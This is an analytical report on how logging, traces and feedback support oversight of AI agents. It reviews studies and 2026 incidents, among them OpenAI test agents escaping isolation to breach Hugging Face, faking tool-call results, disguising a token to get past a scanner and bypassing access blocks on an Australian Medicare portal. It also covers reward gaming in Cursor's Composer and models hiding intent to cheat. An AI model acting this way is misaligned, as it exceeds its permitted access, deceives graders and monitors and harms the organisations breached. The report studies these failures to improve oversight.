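A log that a person can read easily may not be adequate for training. Language models produce text in tokens, and training adjusts the probability of each token the model chose. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "having" as "h" and "aving". When the agent sends this text back to the model as part of the next prompt, the software may split it into "hav" and "ing". A person would see no difference, but training on the second version would adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose.

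Other software may also tidy a model's output before passing it on, for example by repairing a badly formatted tool call. If the log contains only the repaired version, the model will be trained as if it had written that version itself. The record therefore has to include the exact tokens in each prompt and answer, and the probability the model gave each token it chose. Estimating how a new version of a component would have performed requires similar information about the old version's choices.

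Software can also count one run as several training samples if the tokens don't match from one call to the next, or if the agent shortens its history or calls on helper agents. When He and colleagues trained a coding agent, only 36% of runs produced a single sample, and runs averaged 2.4 samples each.

If the software splits a successful run with a reward of 1 into three samples and keeps a failed run with a reward of 0 as one, the average reward is 0.5 per run but 0.75 per sample. With 0.75 as the baseline, the success is only 0.25 above it, while the failure is 0.75 below. He and colleagues recommend averaging over runs, because the way software splits up a record shouldn't affect what the model learns.

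With these details settled, training on about 6,000 examples raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, from 41.8% to 56.4%. Software tests supplied the feedback. The benchmark doesn't measure safety, so the result doesn't show whether the model stayed as safe as before.

### Gradual and sudden harm

Shao and colleagues tested the safety of models every 10 steps for 200 steps of a training process in which the models set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. Safety declined gradually, whereas in the customer-service simulation a memory caused a sudden collapse around round 60. The decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so removing harmful examples would not have prevented it.

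The researchers also tested an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks based on its recent failures. After this training, the agent carried out harmful instructions of the kind it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided fraudulent websites.

Gradual harm is another reason to compare each version with the original. Tests also need to be frequent, because harm can be sudden. If a bad memory enters the refund component just after a weekly test, the component will settle 1,400 claims before the next test.

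Researchers have found that training a model on people's approval can make it better at convincing them that its answers are right without making the answers more accurate. The refund component could learn to write explanations that reviewers accept whether or not the refund amount is right. Its correction rate would then fall, and it could pass its gate without making better decisions. Judging the amount separately from the explanation would reduce this risk.

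### When training makes a record less honest

A model's written reasoning can help an engineer find out why the model made a decision, but it becomes less useful for this once the model is rewarded or penalised for its content. Researchers have found that a model penalised for revealing an intention to cheat can learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training therefore withhold a model's reasoning from the software that grades its attempts.

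The shop might reward its refund component for citing the policy in its reasoning, hoping to improve accountability. The component would then learn to write "policy 9 allows this refund" whether or not the policy influenced the decision. An auditor would learn less from the log, even though it would look better.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader helps, but it doesn't remove all the pressure on it. In the kind of training Luo and colleagues describe, the reward applies to the model's whole output, which can include reasoning. If misleading reasoning happens to lead to a well-rated refund, training makes that reasoning more likely even though the grader never read it. Engineers can create similar pressure by discarding versions whose reasoning looks suspicious until one looks clean.

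The conflict is weaker for records that the model doesn't write. Training can change which payments the component requests, but not what the payment provider records about them, as long as the component has no access to the provider's log. The shop can also set aside some evidence only for checking. If it plants wrong refunds to test its reviewers, or keeps 300 old claims as a final test, those cases should never enter the training data.

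### What to keep so that a change can be undone

Shao and colleagues offer a checklist for agents that change themselves, which recommends recording every change in a log that nobody can alter, saving versions of the agent and marking the safe ones, testing each change for safety before it goes live, and having a reliable way to restore an earlier version. They did not test whether agents that follow the checklist fail less often, but the experiments suggest what each part should cover at each stage.

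| Stage | What the learning process needs | What to save | What to test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: the component keeps a memory | Past cases, with a reliable judgement of each | Dated versions of the memory, and the origin of each entry | Old claims replayed with the new entry, including some the component should refuse |
| 3: software changes prompts, tools or code | Full traces, code and scores of earlier versions | Every version and the one it came from | Claims that the software never saw during its search, and each tool in its new use |
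| 4: training changes the model's weights | Exact tokens, their probabilities, and rewards | Earlier weights and the data behind each update | Unseen claims and safety tests, repeated during training and compared with the original model |

Undoing a change to a memory can be hard because later entries may have been based on it. In the earlier example, the refund component retrieved a bad entry for 140 claims in two weeks. If it stored its decisions as new examples, up to 140 more entries may contain the same mistake, and later decisions may have copied those. Deleting the original entry would leave the newer ones in place. Restoring the memory from two weeks earlier would remove them, but it would also remove everything useful the component had learned from the other 2,660 claims.

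The shop can avoid this choice if each entry records the run that wrote it and the entries retrieved in that run. Staff can then trace the bad entry's descendants and review only those. GEPA keeps a similar record of which earlier prompts each new prompt came from.

The shop should also save the memory, prompts, tools and weights together as one version. Suppose a training update makes the component refund too much, and the shop restores the old weights a week later. If the memory still contains that week's refunds, the old model will probably retrieve and copy them.

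## What has been measured and reported about agents in use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and knew the right answers. People who use agents at work often don't know the right answer and may not check the one the agent gives. Evidence about what they do comes from transcripts, usage data and surveys, much of it from companies that make or sell agents.

### Unchecked work in 45 coding sessions

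Khan and K S, who work at the chip maker Intel, ran Soei on every transcript that the coding agent Copilot had left on Khan's computer between April and October 2026 while working in the code editor VS Code. The 45 sessions were real work, such as testing chips and building web portals. Khan and K S divided them into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. Copilot edited code in 893 of these.

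They wanted to know how often the agent handed its work back without checking anything after its last edit. Running a test, running the changed program and opening the edited page in a browser all counted as checks. They used a set of rules to label each episode as checked or unchecked. Khan read samples of 30 episodes labelled unchecked and revised the rules when he found mistakes.

| Version | Main change to the rules | Episodes labelled unchecked | Sampled "unchecked" labels that were right |
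|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First version | 42.1% | 20 of 30 |
| 2 | Count builds, attempts to load the changed code, and scripts named as tests | 27.4% | No audit |
| 3 | Stop counting commands that only copy files elsewhere | 27.4% | 22 of 30 |
| 4 | Count browser checks and requests to a local web server | 25.1% | 25 of 30 |

The first version overstated the problem because it missed the agent's informal checks of its own work. Of the 3,697 checks that version 4 found, only 4.5% were formal tests, while 40.3% were runs of what the agent had just changed.

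Khan also read 30 episodes that version 4 had labelled checked, and found that one of them was really unchecked. Khan and K S used both error rates to correct the estimate:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

The first product is the share of episodes correctly labelled unchecked, and the second adds the unchecked episodes that the rules missed. The result is 23.4%, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

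That interval is wide because the audit samples were small. It allows only for errors in the labels, so it can't show how much the rate would differ for another developer. Khan also audited rules he had written himself. He describes the audits as blind, but all the episodes in each sample had the same label, so he probably knew what the rules had decided. The audits would have been more convincing if a second person had judged a mixture of labels.

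The agent also kept to-do lists. It marked 322 items complete after editing files for them, and for 186 (57.8%) it ran no check between the edit and the completion. The audit did not cover this figure. It may look worse than it is, because an agent that finishes three items and then tests them together is counted as having completed each one without a check.

Neither percentage is an error rate, because Khan and K S did not measure whether the unchecked code worked. Khan may also have tested some of it himself outside the agent. Their rules count a failed check as a check.

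Soei also found strings that looked like passwords or keys in 1,326 transcript records from 16 of the 45 sessions. People had typed only 44 of these records. The other 1,282 were the agent's messages and the commands it sent to tools, so it appears to have copied secrets it had already seen. Some of the matches may be harmless, since the search included any text that seemed to set a password, but 208 had the format of a real access token and were repeats of five tokens.

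Khan and K S found that some work carried over between sessions. In 24 pairs of sessions, one session read a file that the other had written a median of 8.8 days earlier. A rule that links sessions less than ten minutes apart identified only six of these pairs. An engineer tracing a faulty file to its origin therefore can't rely on session times and needs a record of which session wrote each version. Khan and K S matched files by location rather than content, so a few of their links may be wrong.

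These findings all come from one developer and one product. They were reported in a preprint, and nobody else can inspect the data because the transcripts are private. They are reasonable evidence that unchecked work happens often enough to matter, but not that a quarter of all coding agents' work is unchecked.

### Successful runs with poor methods

Khan and K S cite a second study in support, *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). It examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents had passed the tests for a software repair. The runs came from eight models and 47 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells a coding agent, paid for the research and employs most of the researchers.

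Sahoo and colleagues' program labels each step of a run as exploring, changing code, checking or bookkeeping. It combines several successful runs of the same task into a map of known routes to a solution. It scores another run from 0 to 100, based on how much of a known route the run covers and how orderly its steps are. They call a passing run that scores below 47 a "Lucky Pass", and found 122 of these, or 10.7% of the passing runs.

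This percentage covers several faults, including repeated failed attempts and looping, so it can't be compared directly with the 23.4%. Missing verification is listed as a fault in 94.3% of the Lucky Passes, but only 57 of them, or 5% of all passing runs, contain no checking step. That 5% is a minimum, because other unchecked runs may have scored 47 or more for other reasons. Fifteen of the Lucky Passes took a valid route that was missing from the map.

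Sahoo and colleagues' individual cases are more useful than their headline figure. In one run, GPT-4.1 fixed a bug with a one-line change, ran the tests successfully, and then took another 57 steps reading the same folders. On another task, two runs counted as successes although neither trace contains an edit to the source file. Either the unrepaired code passed the tests or the trace omitted the edit. An evaluator who checked only whether the runs passed would not notice these problems.

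Models also differed in how they worked. One of Claude Opus 4.5's successful runs (0.5%) was a Lucky Pass, compared with 18.7% of the successful runs of its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 also produced 17 of the 19 very short runs that made a fix and stopped without checking it. If a shop replaces the model in its refund component, the component could therefore stop looking up the policy even if most refunds remain correct, which is a good reason to compare traces as well as results after changing models.

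Lucky Passes also matter for training, because several training datasets keep every run that passed its tests. A model trained on these datasets would learn from unchecked guesses as readily as from careful work. Sahoo and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without Lucky Passes, so their study does not measure how much harm these runs do.

### How much freedom users give their agents

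Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and about a million tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's models. The researchers used Claude to classify the data because privacy rules prevented them from reading it.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

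Anthropic interprets the increase as growing trust, but it may also have happened because cautious people stopped using the product. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and the other 80 don't. If 50 of the cautious users leave and everyone else stays, the share rises from 20% to 40% without anybody changing their mind. Anthropic acknowledges that the default setting may also have contributed, since new users needed time to find the alternative.

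Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic suggests that the experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in. They may also have been giving it harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Such an interruption is valuable feedback if the system stores it with the step it concerns, because the user has identified the problem while the agent was still working.

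The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The tool-call data are broader but less detailed. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% as having a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, as irreversible. Anthropic says the estimates of human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. People were less involved in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in very simple ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step of a long task is tedious.

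Anthropic could not reliably link these calls into sessions. It could see that an agent had asked to send a payment, but not necessarily what led to the request or what happened afterwards. A shop that uses Anthropic's model therefore can't count on Anthropic to reconstruct how a refund happened, and has to keep its own trace.

Approval may be a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without manual approval, the default on several plans. It says this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. If that result is confirmed, it would be evidence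 against requiring approval for every step. But the comparison changed who reviewed the actions, not whether the agent kept records, so it provides little evidence about whether agents need records before they get more autonomy.

### Tools that act

People are also downloading more tools that let agents act, rather than just read or analyse. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

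The figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the Bank of England. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* reports that they collected 177,436 publicly available tools in a common format called MCP and measured their use by monthly downloads. AISI's chart caption gives the starting share as 24%, a small difference that doesn't affect the trend. Most of the growth came from tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer.

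Downloads are a rough measure of use. A developer might download a payment tool and never run it, or an automated system might download it every night. Download counts also leave out private tools, such as the one a shop would probably write for its own refunds, and they don't show whether a person approved each action or whether anyone recorded it.

Still, the number of MCP packages that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a payment can be impossible to reverse. The refund component is a comparatively low-risk example, since the shop can at least ask a customer to return €25.

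### Products that learn from their users

A few companies already update their models from production feedback, which is stage 4 on the scale of learning. The best-documented example is Composer, the coding agent in the Cursor editor. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning (RL). According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, Cursor turns billions of tokens from users' interactions into reward signals, trains the model on them and releases a new version every five hours.

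Cursor compared versions in live randomised tests. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. The changes in quality are small, but the comparison is much better evidence than a user survey. An edit that stays in the code is a stronger signal than a click on "accept", because users can accept an edit and later delete it.

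Cursor's model learned to cheat on hard tasks by making deliberately broken tool calls. AI Beat (2026), a blog, explains that Cursor had been filtering malformed calls out of the training data, so the model received no penalty for them.

A refund component could learn the same behaviour. Suppose it earns 1 point for a correct refund, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets only 30% of difficult claims right. Its average reward for attempting a difficult claim is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the training software discards every request that is too badly formatted for the payment service to read, the component receives no penalty for sending one. Training then makes the penalised attempts less likely and the badly formatted requests relatively more likely. Deleting invalid records as routine data cleaning would, in this case, remove the evidence that the component failed.

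Composer's second way of exploiting the rewards was to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalized for an edit it didn't make. Daily Dose of Data Science, which publishes machine learning courses, reports that Cursor corrected both problems by changing the rewards. Cursor treated broken calls as bad examples and adjusted the reward for asking questions.

This complicates one of Anthropic's findings. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic treats such pauses as a useful form of oversight. They may well be, but the number of questions doesn't show whether an agent needed information or was avoiding a penalty. Finding out requires reading the content of the trace to see what the agent already knew and whether the answer changed what it did next.

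Cursor's method also depends on a lot of fast feedback. Cursor says that the reward signal is noisy and that it needs large batches of data to make progress. It prefers to train each version on data from that same version. If a shop released a new refund component every five hours, it would go through 288 versions during its 60-day wait for disputes, so nearly every dispute would concern a version replaced long ago.

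Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns from which suggestions users accept or reject. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Cursor. A shop that settles 200 refunds a day would need about 5,500 years to collect that many. Cursor reports that a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones.

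Acceptance rates can also overstate how useful a system is. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to also measure how many accepted characters remained in users' code. With the new model, that number rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Similarly, a refund component judged by the share of its decisions that staff accept could score well by handling only easy €5 claims and escalating everything else.

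These are companies' accounts of their own products, so they may leave out failures. They still support the claim about records in one respect, since Cursor could not have trained on its users' behaviour without recording it. They also show that a company with detailed records, constant feedback and randomised tests can still teach its model to avoid work if it counts the wrong outcomes.

### What surveys and published studies cover

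Surveys cover more kinds of organisation than one company's usage data. According to Anthropic's summary, *Measuring Agents in Production*, the study with 86 survey respondents, found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. That is consistent with the gates described earlier, but it doesn't show that the gates kept the agents simple. Companies may have found that a short, supervised process was good enough.

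*Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 published studies of agents in software development. Only 13 of the agents were developed and evaluated in industry, and the rest were academic prototypes. The most mature uses were in testing and running software, where a program can check the result. To limit risk, companies generally used agents only for tasks whose results they could check.

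This suggests that the most important condition for autonomy may be that someone can check the result. If nobody can, a detailed record may not help much. A log of the refund component's steps is useful partly because the shop has a written policy to compare them with. If the shop asked an agent to write a slogan, a perfect log wouldn't show whether the slogan was any good.

Counting published studies is a poor way to measure use, because companies can use agents heavily without publishing anything about them. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found few industrial studies of agents that write code, yet software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data.

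### Why usage data can't settle the question of cause

None of these sources compares organisations that recorded their agents' actions with similar ones that didn't, so they can't show whether records make more autonomy safer. A simple comparison could make records look harmful, because companies may tend to install tracing after an agent causes trouble. Those with good records would then have had more failures than those without, even though the records didn't cause them.

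Anthropic reported that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product improved during those months, the staff had more practice, and a better agent needs less help in any case, so these figures don't show that intervening less made the agent more successful. Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, so a change in its judgement could affect the measured success rate.

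Cursor's randomised tests avoid most of these problems, but they measure only the effect of giving users a newly trained model instead of the previous one. To learn what records contribute, researchers would have to vary the records themselves.

Khan and K S have proposed an experiment in which at least 16 developers would review replayed coding sessions, with some tasks falsely marked as complete. In one condition, the display would separate what the agent claimed from what a check had confirmed. The researchers would measure how many false completions the developers accepted in each condition. This would test whether a better record helps people catch unfinished work, but not whether they repair it or whether the agent fails less often later.

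### Whether logging everything costs too much

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive for companies, but they give no figure for the cost. Their example is a bank whose agents check new customers' identities, fetch credit histories and look for compliance risks. They want companies to choose what to log and to monitor risky uses more closely than routine ones.

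Soei's ledger, by contrast, seems to need little storage or computing time. It reduced 76.1 MB of transcripts to 15.2 MB, or 20% of the original size. One laptop core took 2.34 seconds to read and filter the transcripts and 0.34 seconds to verify the whole chain of records. Khan and K S conclude that these requirements are no argument against keeping a durable history, at least at this scale.

But the ledger is small partly because it leaves out the content of decisions. In the experiments described earlier, models needed that content to find faulty steps, so the ledger cannot replace the full log that Srikumar and Nguyen consider impractical.

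A better argument against them is how small the original transcripts are. Khan's five months of work took up 76 MB, content included. Transcripts from 10,000 developers with the same habits would take up 761 GB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, so storing text costs little if each piece is stored once.

Storing the complete input to every model call takes a lot of space, because each input usually repeats the conversation so far. If a run has 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the finished conversation contains 100,000 tokens, but the 50 inputs add up to 2.55 million. A log that stores each message once and lists which messages went into each call can preserve the same information in about 4% of the space.

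Some simple limits on how much history a tool reads also exclude more than they appear to. Certain tools reload only 2 MiB of each transcript after a restart or look only at the last 24 hours. In Khan's data, the size limit would have put 48.1% of the material out of reach, although only six of the 45 transcripts exceeded it. Nineteen sessions lasted longer than the 24-hour window. Long sessions were the most likely to need a record, since people forget some of the steps in a job that takes a week.

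Srikumar and Nguyen make a stronger case about the cost of reading logs than about the cost of storing them. They report that one of Anthropic's systems for checking model output in real time added more than 20% to computing costs, roughly what OpenAI estimates for its training monitor. Anthropic later cut the extra cost from 23% to about 1% by running a simple check on everything and the expensive check only on suspicious cases. The shop could do the same by comparing every refund with the policy's limits and using a second model to examine only the unusual ones.

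The staff time spent reviewing alerts is harder to reduce. Suppose a bank's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and 50 are wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 2% of the good ones will raise 239 alerts, only 40 of them real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the bank needs about 40 hours of staff time every day. Recording less wouldn't help much, because reviewers would have less evidence for dismissing the 199 false alarms.

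Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where companies learned to record perhaps one packet of data in every thousand. Sampling works for spotting unusual patterns in traffic, but not for refunds, where the shop may need the trace of any particular payment. Varying how long the shop keeps the content makes more sense. It could store every full trace until the 60 days for disputes have passed, then delete everything except the ledger entries and the cases it needs for testing.

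Srikumar and Nguyen agree that restrictions on agents matter, but say they work only for failures that someone predicted. They are replying to the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of watching them. The shop's €50 limit would stop a €900 refund but did not stop the €40 refund for the cracked lamp.

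## Incidents investigated from agents' records

When an agent does real damage, investigators must rely on whatever records exist, with no known answer to check their findings against. A few incidents from 2025 and 2026 are public in enough detail to show what the operator had recorded, who read it and when, and what nobody could establish afterwards. Most involve OpenAI, perhaps because it has published long accounts of its own failures.

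### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a given software flaw. The agents ran in isolated environments that should have kept them from reaching the internet or one another. But according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they left each other messages in a shared store of software packages, got onto the internet on 8 July, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

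Both companies recorded this, but neither could identify the attacker from its own records alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security signals. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, it had reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company still didn't know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a commercial one.

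OpenAI knew which models it was running but not what they had done. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI then discovered who was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the address of OpenAI's package store.

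The identification therefore came from matching details in records kept by two companies. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's records contained signs of trouble from May onwards, and its staff saw several of them.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team observed it, but the tests continued |
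| 27 June | Scanning of the internal research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator account in the package store | Responders took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known route. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the package store's access rights | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert |

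The alert of 27 June is the most useful for judging what records can do. The monitoring worked, and the people who investigated correctly concluded that agents were using the package store as a message board. Yet by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents were still unaware of the board or its significance on 5 and 6 July. More detailed logs would not have helped, because the responders already had the important fact. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing and failing to act on several such signs.

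OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The decision of 27 June may have looked more reasonable at the time, since an agent in a test of hacking skills might well scan a network. To judge it fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts the team had received and how many were harmless. If 199 of the last 200 were harmless, stopping the run after every alert would have disrupted a lot of legitimate testing, but asking a senior colleague would have taken little time.

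The repair of early July also failed. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and about 47 hours later agents used a different weakness to reach the internet through it again. Responders had closed the route they found in the records, but the agents still had the same reason to look for another. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. A developer who had made these counts earlier might have removed the impossible tasks, which would probably have helped more than blocking one route.

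The response to the alert of 19 July was faster than the earlier ones but still took five and a half hours. Before responders began stopping the runs, agents had read 956 entries in a service that stores OpenAI's secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### Training records read afterwards

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and outputs from millions of training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the main model in the attack, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward, so the run would have looked like a success from the score alone.

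OpenAI measured how often agents in one training run communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that counted all unauthorised messages equally would have missed the change.

OpenAI had mostly monitored models' reasoning in its employees' coding agents, not in training and tests. The evidence was in the records during training, but nobody had searched them for this behaviour. The reviewers who later searched them had the advantage of knowing what to look for.

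OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models. It's also building a tool that can halt all runs of a given kind at once, and a protocol that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run. The protocol is the measure most closely related to the failure of 27 June.

### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine part of the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about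 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents' reasoning helped explain why they broke into Hugging Face. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agent had expected to find the benchmark's data and reference solutions there, and that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. Wijk and colleagues agree about the cheating but think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce the answer to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in a forbidden way.

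OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents were trying to get around an obstacle that did not exist. A list of their actions alone would hardly have revealed this. The investigators could also check the agents' written reasoning against their messages to each other on the board. They found exceptions too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, mentions an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part.

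Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the dataset contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A shop could do a similar check by picking 100 refunds from its payment provider's statement and counting how many have a full trace.

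The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them, using 20 exact times from OpenAI as a check. Resets of the agents' environments had erased parts of many transcripts. A large fraction of the agents stopped at about the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They think it unlikely that agents edited the message board, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to edit it.

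Reading the records was as hard as obtaining them. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For instance, one analysis did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. The investigators doubted they would have noticed if the model had deliberately misled them.

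Hugging Face first tried to analyze its log with commercial models, but they refused to process it because it contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

### False results in genuine transcripts

The agents also worked on falsifying their own records. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents faked tool calls so that the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials like this, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

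OpenAI's own report seems to contradict this, saying that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Perhaps OpenAI meant that no agent had edited a log after it was stored, or that its monitors used a different copy. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

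Tamper-evident logs don't show that an agent falsified a result before it was recorded, because the hash chain only detects changes made after an entry is stored. If the refund component could replace the payment service's reply, its log might contain "payment refused" for a €40 refund that went through. The shop would have to check the provider's statement to discover the error. Complete traces still help, because the agents' preparations for faking a tool call were visible in their transcripts.

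### Monitoring as a condition of use

OpenAI's account of pausing and then restoring a long-task model comes closer to supporting the claim that more autonomous agents require logging, instrumentation and feedback, because OpenAI made monitoring a condition of restoring access.

Before the pause, OpenAI had instructed the model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and posted the results on a public website instead. The record made it easy to establish what had happened. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other researchers had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it.

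In another run, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model disguised the token to get past the scanner and openly wrote that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that a safeguard that checks actions one at a time can allow every step of a run even when the outcome is unacceptable. Its new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

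OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of cases in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The reruns did not always go the same way as the originals, so the comparison is inexact. OpenAI also reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access. This is encouraging, but the evidence is partly circular because the monitor is one of the ways OpenAI would detect evasion.

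OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face. It was therefore monitoring whole runs in one part of the company while agents in another part ran tests without such monitoring. The agents in those tests, which used ExploitGym, also had fewer safeguards, many impossible tasks, and instructions to attack software. OpenAI estimates that its production instructions and software alone can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in that benchmark, so monitoring may explain little of the difference in behaviour between the two groups.

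### The Medicare portal and tests run by others

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. According to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, it reportedly got around repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of a Medicare statistics service, where it opened files and wrote others to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

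This was an ordinary research task, not a test of hacking skills. A person reading the trace would have seen several refusals followed by a success, a pattern simple software can look for. The refund component could produce a similar trace if it asked to pay €90, hit its €50 limit, and then made two payments of €45.

Australian officials said that no personal Medicare information was known to have been accessed. The strength of that assurance depends on the logs at both ends. OpenAI's transcript could show which files its agent requested and what it received, while the portal's log could show what the portal sent and what changed on the server. If either had gaps, the officials' statement would fall well short of establishing that no personal information was accessed.

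Anthropic had a comparable delay. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Again, the people running the tests believed the agents were contained, so they had less reason to read the transcripts closely.

Sometimes the developer doesn't hold the agent's records. In August, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unapproved actions in tests run by outsiders, including the UK's AISI. AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that Anthropic was working with AISI to get more details for its own investigation. The developer can't repair its model until the tester shares the transcripts, so they should agree on access before the test starts.

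### Ratings that rewarded flattery

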